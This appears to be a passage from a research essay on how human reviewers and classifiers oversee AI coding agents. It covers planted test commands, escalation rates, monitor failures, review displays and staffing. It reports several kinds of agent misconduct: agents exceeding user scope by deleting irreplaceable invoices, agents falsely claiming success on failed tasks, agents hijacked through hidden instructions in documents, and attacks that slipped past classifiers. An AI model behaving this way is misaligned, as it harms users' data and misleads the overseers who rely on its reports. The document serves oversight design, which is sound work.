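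Fake emails can also do harm. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy apologised to its staff for a test email that had promised a $650 holiday bonus. The test was realistic, since criminals would send the same message, but people who feel cheated by their employer may report less afterwards. This objection is much weaker for fake commands, which needn't play on anyone's hopes or fears, but it would return if reviewers were punished for missing them. *Covert Testing*, a page on which the TSA explains its tests to the public, says they are meant to find weaknesses in the system, not to catch an officer missing something. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fictional weapons, according to Buser and colleagues.

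### Test items for agent actions

The safest way to plant a harmful action is to change only the text that the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did in its experiment on permission prompts. Suppose the web shop's agent asks to run its tests. The review screen could display `rm -rf /srv/shop/old-exports` instead, while the agent waits as usual. Nothing runs, whatever the reviewer clicks. The screen then reveals that the command was planted, explains what it would have done, and shows the real command for a separate decision.

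That last step matters more in real work than in a test environment. If approving the fake text also released the command behind it, the agent would run something that nobody had read. Airports likewise make screeners inspect the bag again without the fictional gun. The fake command should also exist only in the display, not in the queue of commands waiting to run, so that a software fault can't execute it.

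Revealing each test immediately also keeps reviewers from mistaking real harmful actions for tests. With 200 planted items and 10 real ones a day, about 95% of the harmful actions a reviewer sees are tests, so a reviewer who stops a real one may well assume it was another test and move on without telling anyone. If the screen always reveals a test within a second, a reviewer who sees no message knows that the danger could be real and that somebody should find out why the agent tried the action. Buser and colleagues warn about the opposite error, in which a screener hears that no test item was present and concludes that the bag is safe. Any message shown after a non-test action should therefore say that the action was not a test and still needs checking.

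Fake commands can have flaws, just as fake X-rays do. A command that deletes a folder the project doesn't have, or that has nothing to do with the agent's task, will stand out because it is implausible rather than because it is harmful. A fake delete command should name a real folder with real contents, so that a careful reviewer who opens the folder finds a good reason to refuse. If a command is harmful only in a certain context, the company has to supply that context too. For example, to plant something like the `npm run analyze` trap from the browser game, it would have to display a fake script as well as a fake command.

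The mix of test items deserves as much thought as their number. Wolfe and colleagues found that adding common targets of one kind did not help people find rare targets of another kind, which suggests that a hundred fake disk wipes would do little to help reviewers detect stolen keys. A company could start with test items based on its own incidents and near misses, then add the kinds of harm that would hurt it most. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 60% or more of the fictional items were bombs, presumably because bombs would do the most harm.

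The test items should include some harmless lookalikes, such as `rm -rf dist/`, to check whether reviewers are refusing everything that begins with `rm`. Refusals of the agent's own commands are a poor measure of false alarms, because developers also refuse commands that are safe but unwanted. Buser and colleagues had the same difficulty, since airport screeners stop many bags for oversized liquids rather than weapons.

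Reviewers gradually learn to recognise any fixed set of test items. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and hit rates still rose slowly. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90%. The TSA's testers switch to harder tests once officers begin to recognise the old ones. An AI model could write new variants of the test commands every week, and the company could hold some back to check whether reviewers have learned to recognise harm or only last month's examples. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, held back attacks in this way when it tested auto mode's classifier for Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and, after Anthropic had improved the classifier, tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier then caught about half of the attacks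 it had previously missed. Testing human reviewers on the same attacks would show directly which ones people miss and classifiers catch, and the reverse.

Reviewers should know that testing happens, but not when. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the testing, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. Secrecy would gain little, because the first reviewer to catch a test would tell the others. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful, but the company benefits from that care for as long as it keeps planting items.

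Occasional covert tests would cover what fake text can't. A tester could have an agent actually attempt something harmful in a copy of the company's systems, then see whether the reviewer notices, whether the warning reaches somebody who can act on it, and how long they take to stop the agent.

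## Which actions should reach a person

Planting test items increases the share of harmful actions a reviewer sees by adding fake ones. A company can also increase that share by removing harmless actions from the reviewer's stream. For example, a classifier can check every action first and escalate only the suspicious ones to a person.

### From 10,000 actions to 109

Auto mode's classifier flagged 89% of harmful actions in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose a classifier with that rate also flags 1% of harmless actions, which is an assumed figure. It would flag about 9 of the 10 harmful actions and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones in the company's daily stream. Reviewers would see 109 actions a day, about 8% of them harmful, compared with 0.1% of the full stream. They could spend two minutes on each and finish in under four hours, whereas reading all 10,000 actions at ten seconds each would take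 about 28.

A flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by the classifier's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 89, so the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:11. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the ratio would be only 9. Reviewers would get about 1,000 actions a day, and fewer than 1% would be harmful. Either way, the classifier misses one harmful action a day, and reviewers won't see it unless the company also checks some unflagged actions.

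### How many harmless actions classifiers flag

In Anthropic's auto mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Other actions go to a quick first stage, which outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage then reasons about the actions it flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

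The second stage also lets more harm through. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. Because the sample is so small, the full system's true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The table applies these rates to the company's 10,000 actions.

| Classifier | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flagged actions that are harmful |
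|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates (89% and 1%) | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage wrongly clears one harmful action a day. To catch it, the company could ask people to read the 810 or so actions that the first stage flags and the second clears. But only about 0.13% of those are harmful, hardly more than in the full stream, so the reviewers would again be looking for one harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones.

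Classifiers do much worse when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifiers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The 128 tasks included requests to cancel jobs or clean up old files, often without saying exactly which ones. The classifiers blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions and approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the intended scope. Codex's classifier blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones, so a reviewer who saw only the actions it blocked would be no more likely to find harm than one who picked actions at random. The tasks were hard by design, so these rates aren't necessarily typical of routine work.

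The text of a command also may not show what it does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated workspace, gives an AI model a report of the effects, and undoes them if the model rejects them. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, and on 102 matching tasks in which the same command ran a harmless tool. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35% under six existing systems.

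A report like Caper's could also help a person. For action 8 in the web shop, it would list the deleted invoices, though it wouldn't show that they were the only copies. The method can't safely try out sending an email or anything else that a rollback can't undo.

False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless cases a researcher includes in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested software that looks for signs that an attacker has taken over an agent. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks and the rest were a mixture of both harmless kinds, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. A company that measures false alarms only on routine work will underestimate how many its reviewers get.

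### What people add to a classifier

Anthropic compared its testers with the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands and reports that the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
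| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0%. If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%, so having testers check every command as well would add only 0.6 percentage points.

Human reviewers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Commands that the classifier misses therefore seem to be harder for people to catch too. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could have produced this pattern.

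Letting people overrule the classifier could do much more damage. If the testers had made the final decision on every command it blocked, they would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 (13%). A company that escalates flagged actions needs far more attentive reviewers than these testers.

### Reviewers who see only flagged actions

People who see only flagged actions should be better at spotting harmful ones. Harm is much more common among flagged actions, so reviewers should need less evidence before judging one harmful. They also have more time for each action, and the flag warns them that something may be wrong, a warning that was absent from Anthropic's experiment. They are also less likely to approve prompts out of habit if they see only a few a day.

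The prevalence formula gives a rough idea of the possible gain. When the odds of harm rise 89-fold, the best cut-off falls by ln(89)/d′. The table assumes reviewers lower their cut-off by half that amount, as people in search experiments tend to do. It also assumes that reviewers' d′ stays the same and that a miss is as bad as 100 wrong stops. The inattentive reviewer starts with the testers' hit rate and the guessed false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

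| Who decides on flagged actions | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped | Daily cost, in wrong stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 8.9 | 100 | 210 |
| Inattentive reviewer, no adjustment | 1.3 | 0 | 870 |
| Inattentive reviewer, half adjustment | 4.5 | 2 | 550 |
| Good team, half adjustment | 8.7 | 8 | 140 |

On these assumptions, a good team would be worth having because it would release nearly all the harmless actions while losing very little of the classifier's protection. An inattentive reviewer would do more harm than good, even after adjusting. Both would probably do worse in practice than the table shows, because the classifier has already cleared the harmless actions that were easiest to recognise. Reviewers may also come to assume that the classifier catches everything.

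Wrong stops by the classifier are less of a burden than the table suggests, because they needn't involve a person. Claude Code tells the agent why an action was blocked, and the agent looks for another way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same process in Codex and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and ran without review. An AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

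So the user gets three questions instead of 720, all about tasks where the agent is stuck. That is a sensible use of the user's time, but it means the user doesn't check the 713 approvals or anything inside the sandbox.

A company shouldn't rely on the agent to ask for help. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found that 64 of an agent's 71 failures on desktop computing tasks ended with the agent claiming success. They built a separate alarm that watches for signs such as repeated changes of plan. A company can set a limit on false alarms in advance, using only records of successful runs. With the limit at 10%, the alarm caught 42% of failures and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. A company could choose the limit to match the number of alarms its staff can investigate. However, Kumar and colleagues sent their alarms to a stronger AI model, and a failed task isn't necessarily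 harmful.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Sessions with manual approval also had the higher rate at every other level of severity.

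These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose 5 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the safety systems flag all of them. If they also flag 75 other sessions with manual approval and 205 in auto mode, then 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions are harmful, even though harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

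The users and their work probably differed as well. Auto mode was optional at the time, and some engineers turn it off when they work on live systems, where serious harm is most likely. An AI model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with planted commands is much stronger evidence.

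### When escalating more makes review worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to ask how many actions a classifier should escalate if each review tires the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C actions. Reliability then falls by 0.02 per action, the slope Turan sets, until it reaches the minimum, r_min, of 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is 100% through the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th on.

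Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that an AI model had scored for risk. Escalating more of them means the model lets fewer dangerous actions through by itself, but the reviewer is in a worse state when reviewing many of the dangerous actions that are escalated.

| Actions before reliability falls (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
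|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, which assumes fatigue, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two thirds in all three cases. The slope and the minimum are also assumptions, and Turan says the simulation measures nothing about real people.

The "two thirds" shouldn't be a target, because Turan had labelled two thirds of the actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. In ordinary work, the best share would be far smaller. Suppose five people review the company's 10,000 actions, and C is 50. If they read 2,000 each, they spend most of the day at 20% reliability and catch about 2 of the 10 harmful actions. If they share the 109 flagged actions, nobody reads more than 22, and they catch all 9 harmful ones among them.

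The model overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in a session. It also leaves out breaks, false alarms by the reviewer and the effect of prevalence. But several mechanisms covered so far, including habit and learned trust, would also make reviewers worse as harmless prompts pile up. The general conclusion holds even if tiredness isn't the cause, as long as each extra harmless prompt reduces the attention that later prompts get.

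### Whether AI reviewers also check less

Boredom doesn't affect a classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session had lasted. But an AI reviewer that can vary how much it checks may check less if it predicts few errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs written by a smaller model. Each brief had nine figures, and Sonnet could look up the sources one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines would therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

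The model reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. When Lijo truthfully gave an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line in every review. Lijo then gave a rate of 3% when 30% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure, compared with none when Lijo gave the true rate. A warning to treat claims about the writer's track record as unverified barely helped.

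This resembles complacency but has a different cause. Each review was a separate session, so the model couldn't have got used to finding nothing. It checked less because someone had told it that errors were rare. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A company could avoid the problem by not giving its AI reviewer an error rate, or by requiring a fixed set of checks. The experiment involved only one model, and it provides little evidence about errors that really are rare, because none of the briefs in the condition with a stated 2% error rate contained an error.

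### Who should decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards automatic decisions by default. The case for this depends on how people respond to approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts lead users to turn off all protection, write rules that allow almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand. A classifier that misses one harmful action in ten is much better than any of these outcomes.

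The argument is weaker when the alternative is careful review. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In tests on synthetic cases, the AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex refused about 90% of actions that went too far, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security. Outside testers have also got harmful actions past auto mode's classifier. It missed 12% of their attacks at first, and 7% across all the tests after Anthropic improved it. Both companies sell these agents and benefit when the agents run longer without a person.

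A second position is that people should decide only when a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic takes this view alongside the first, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers rely on) themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who work this way. One at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when an agent is changing production systems. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, reads an agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted.

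If a person takes two minutes to review an action and catches half of the harmful ones, reviewing an action whose damage would take 100 minutes to fix saves time on average only when the chance of harm is above 4%. If the damage would take 10,000 minutes to fix, the threshold is 0.04%. So the web shop's developer should review a command that deletes customer records even if a classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless.

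But choosing actions by their stakes, unlike choosing them by suspicion, doesn't make harm more common among them. If one production change in a thousand is harmful, the reviewer faces the same prevalence as before, with fewer actions to read. Anthropic's advice assumes that people become careful when the stakes are high. That's plausible, and the Gusto engineer seems to be an example, but Anthropic's experiment couldn't test the assumption because it put none of the testers' own work at risk. The safest arrangement for high-stakes changes is to require approval from both the classifier and the person, so that a careless click can't release something the classifier has blocked. Auto mode already does something similar for the most serious data leaks. Its classifier is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

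The third position is about authority and accountability rather than detection. Turan argues that people should hand decisions to a classifier only by consent, for particular kinds of action, and with the right to take those decisions back. An automatic default fits this poorly, because a user who never opens the settings hasn't really consented to it. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he didn't like Claude acting on his behalf with them, an objection that would apply even if the classifier never made a mistake.

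Asking a person to approve actions doesn't by itself give that person control, though. Someone who approves a command without reading it hasn't made a decision, but may still take the blame for the result. The Gusto engineer said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That responsibility is a good reason to read the prompts that matter, but it doesn't justify generating hundreds of others.

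Unlike a classifier, people know what they meant. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tests, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits. Anthropic likewise found that when its classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

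Users can supply this knowledge at the start instead of at every prompt. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request saying whose files, which environment and which project the agent could touch. With that sentence added, the share of out-of-scope actions that the three classifiers missed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of authorised actions they blocked fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents ran all the tasks again with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

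Real users wouldn't do as well, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key and left out nothing that mattered. If asked to list what the agent mustn't do, the web shop's developer probably wouldn't have thought of last year's invoices, but "delete only temporary files" would have covered them.

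## How to organise the reviewer's work

Once a company has decided which actions a person should review, it still has to decide what the reviewer sees, how long they work and what happens when they refuse an action.

### Plans, single actions and batches

A reviewer can approve a plan before the agent starts, each action as it comes up, or a batch of finished work. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This seems to be a strong argument for reviewing plans.

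Several things unrelated to safety could explain the gap. A plan is in plain language, and it arrives when the developer has just described the task and remembers what they wanted. Rejecting it sets the developer back little because the agent hasn't done any work yet. Plans also raise matters of taste, such as which software library to use, so a developer can disagree with a safe agent's plan, whereas a request to run the tests gives them nothing to disagree with. And developers who ask for a plan probably want to check it.

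To show that people catch more harm in plans, researchers would have to plant harmful steps in some plans and count how many the reviewers caught. If harmful plans are about as rare as harmful actions, nearly all of the 39% of plans that reviewers rejected were harmless.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents, such as Devin, that replace approval of each step with approval of the plan. Reviewing only the plan misses harm that arises while the agent carries it out. The web shop's agent would have proposed to correct the date format, run the tests, update the changelog and commit the result. It deleted the old invoices in action 8 only because the disk filled up along the way, so even a perfect reviewer of the plan would not have prevented the deletion. Plan review is better suited to catching an agent that has misunderstood the task, before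 it wastes an hour.

Checking an agent's work at intermediate points may be a good compromise. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that this cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't measure how much harm people caught.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present the whole batch as a diff. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, about 1% of ten-action batches contain a harmful one, so each decision is ten times as likely to involve harm. But the reviewer has nearly as much to read, and one bad action may be harder to notice among nine good ones. Batch review also comes too late to stop irreversible actions, unless the agent works on a copy until somebody approves. The diff would have to cover the server's files as well as the code, because the web shop's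 code diff looked perfect.

A company can also ask people to decide about whole classes of action in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the study mentioned earlier of 113 people without a professional software background. Their simulated day included 18 actions by an AI agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed each action themselves, and an AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group first wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

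The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed every action and 54% for the AI reviewer. The rules themselves caused few of these failures. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked.

These people saw fewer prompts, 11 on average instead of 18, yet they approved more of the excessive actions. Perhaps the rules led them to consider whether they generally allowed that kind of action instead of whether they had requested this one. The result is a reason to doubt that attention recovers whenever the number of prompts falls, although excessive actions were so common in this test that their rarity can't explain why people missed them.

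### Faster review without more errors caught

A reviewer needs some record of what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how the design of that record affects how well people find an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps beside screenshots.

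The researchers began with the existing display, which listed the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six people noticed. People found the list long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

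The next study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. People caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions. The checklist took nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others.

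People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The flowchart may have encouraged this, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent had carried out each one properly.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

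| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People using the new display caught the same number of errors as before. They seem to have caught them faster, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. They also became more confident, most of all when they were wrong. A company that measured only its reviewers' speed and confidence would have judged the display a success.

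Participants in this study could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. They were also checking answers to questions, not looking for harm. Still, the result is a good reason to measure hit rates before adopting a display that reviewers like.

### What to put on the screen

The misplaced confidence may be explained by the checklist's reliance on the agent's own record of its work. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. Similarly, one person in the first study believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping basket, although the browser showed that the agent had added two.

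Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a display that relies on a separate program's record of what the agent does, including which files it used to make other files, and never on the agent's own description. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A document with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains the full rows.

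Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four displays, with 20 people per display. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the approval rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
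| The action's exact details as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

The hit rate rose from 45% with the least detailed display to 76% with the most detailed. Part of the increase came from people stopping more requests of every kind. If they had only lowered their criterion enough to produce the extra false alarms, the hit rate would have reached about 57%. The other 19 points or so reflect a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which a warning or pep talk would be unlikely to provide.

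Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them reduced harmful approvals by a further eight percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. This result and the 13 errors caught under both of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' displays suggest that a company should first make sure the decisive fact is on the screen, and then consider its layout. The final display showed what the action would do but left the reviewer to judge whether it was a violation, which may be why it didn't produce the overconfidence that the green ticks did.

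The volunteers saw only correct statements. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the program could easily approve the violations it misses, so the screen should indicate where evidence is missing. It should also give people time to compare sources. Eight of the 22 people in Tang and colleagues' study described switching between an agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as the screen changed.

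Showing reviewers what has changed since the last approval would save them from rereading everything. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for this when the agent revised its plan. The argument for it is an analogy with code review, where developers routinely read only the changed lines. There is a stronger argument for making an approval lapse if the details of the action change afterwards, since the agent could otherwise run something that nobody has seen.

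Reviewers of long tasks also need a way to pick out the changes that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models could do this by reading real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected. The best model scored about 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision the user objected to. A list from such a model could direct a reviewer's attention, but it would leave out many important changes.

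Reviewers should also see whether they can undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues suggest showing this in permission prompts. The support comes from decision theory, not from an experiment on prompts. The more harm a miss would do, the less evidence a reviewer should need before refusing. If the prompt doesn't show whether an action can be undone, a reviewer has to guess the harm, and actions 7 and 8 in the web shop look the same. The prompt for action 8 might instead read "deletes 1,204 invoices; no backup found". This information has to be right, however, because a false "can be undone" would make reviewers less careful with an action they can't reverse.

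Finally, the screen can require reviewers to make a judgement instead of making "approve" the easy choice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as which assumption the approval rests on. The evidence comes mostly from people taking advice from AI systems, not from people approving long streams of actions, and initial research suggests that users like systems that require this less. Reviewers would also start answering a fixed question out of habit. For action 8, a better question would be "Where is the second copy of these files?", because a reviewer can't answer it without looking.

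The approval system should also limit the damage a hasty click can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Its system, Conleash, limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one folder. If someone carelessly approves deletions in a temporary folder, the approval doesn't cover old invoices stored elsewhere, though the boundary doesn't make anyone more attentive.

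### Shifts, second readers and the right to refuse

Research on vigilance suggests that time limits matter most for people who watch agents live, but even reviewers who set their own pace need relief from a busy queue. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between work done with AI and the same work done without it. Rotation gives people a rest and also keeps up their knowledge of the systems they review, though the support for this second benefit is Bainbridge's argument about plant operators rather than an experiment with agents.

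An agent's task may outlast the reviewer's shift. The next reviewer won't have seen the earlier actions and may not know what the user ruled out. It would help if the outgoing reviewer left a written handover with the original instructions, the actions approved so far and any open doubts.

A second reviewer helps only if the two people judge independently and either can stop the action. Majority votes can make detection worse when harm is rare, and people who see a colleague's approval may follow it. The second reviewer should therefore see the action without the first reviewer's decision. It also helps if the two reviewers know different things. Two developers may both approve a deletion that someone in accounts would have questioned.

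Mitchell and colleagues also recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. A developer waiting for an agent to finish does benefit, which is a reason to give the job to someone else, but the developer also knows what they meant by the request. A company can partly solve this problem by having the developer write down the limits at the start and a separate reviewer check actions against them. Hossain and colleagues' display shows those limits word for word.

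The separate reviewer needs authority to stop work without being punished for it. With harm at 0.1% of actions, 22 of every 23 stops by even the good team from the earlier examples would be wrong. A manager who counted wrong stops against reviewers would therefore penalise nearly every stop, including those that a sensible policy requires. Mitchell and colleagues advise removing targets for volume and rewarding good oversight instead. No experiment with agents shows how much this would raise the hit rate, but the effect of rewards on people's criterion in search experiments makes it clear enough that the rate would rise.

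An unanswered request shouldn't count as approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from the cloud company AWS for its customers, recommends a time limit on each request, after which the system passes it to someone else or blocks the action. It also recommends several reviewers for some high-risk operations. This is a supplier's advice rather than evidence that the arrangement works, but it is clearly better than letting actions through because an overloaded team hasn't reached them.

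### What Article 14 requires

European law will make some of this compulsory for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
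- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. It doesn't set a minimum share of harmful actions that reviewers must catch, or a limit on how long someone may review. A company could therefore train its reviewers well and give them a stop button without knowing whether they catch 10% or 90% of harmful actions.

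Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires only awareness of automation bias, and that it divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. The companies that use the system control the shifts, the workload and the incentives. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

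Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A company may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Either person can therefore block the action, which is the right rule for catching rare errors.

These duties do not apply yet, although the Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the other EU laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to move the dates. An agent that fixes invoice dates would probably not count as high-risk,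 so for many coding agents Article 14 is a useful standard rather than a legal duty.

### Staffing a stream of 50,000 actions

Suppose a larger company's agents take 50,000 actions a day, and 50 of them (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier flags 500 actions and holds them until a person decides. It catches 89% of harmful actions, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, so about 45 of the flagged actions are harmful and the classifier misses five or six harmful actions a day. Reviewers also read 200 random unflagged actions and 60 planted test items. They spend two minutes on each item, which gives them time to open a folder or read a script.

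| | Items per day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions | 500 | 16.7 |
| Random sample of unflagged actions | 200 | 6.7 |
| Test items | 60 | 2.0 |
| Total | 760 | 25.3 |

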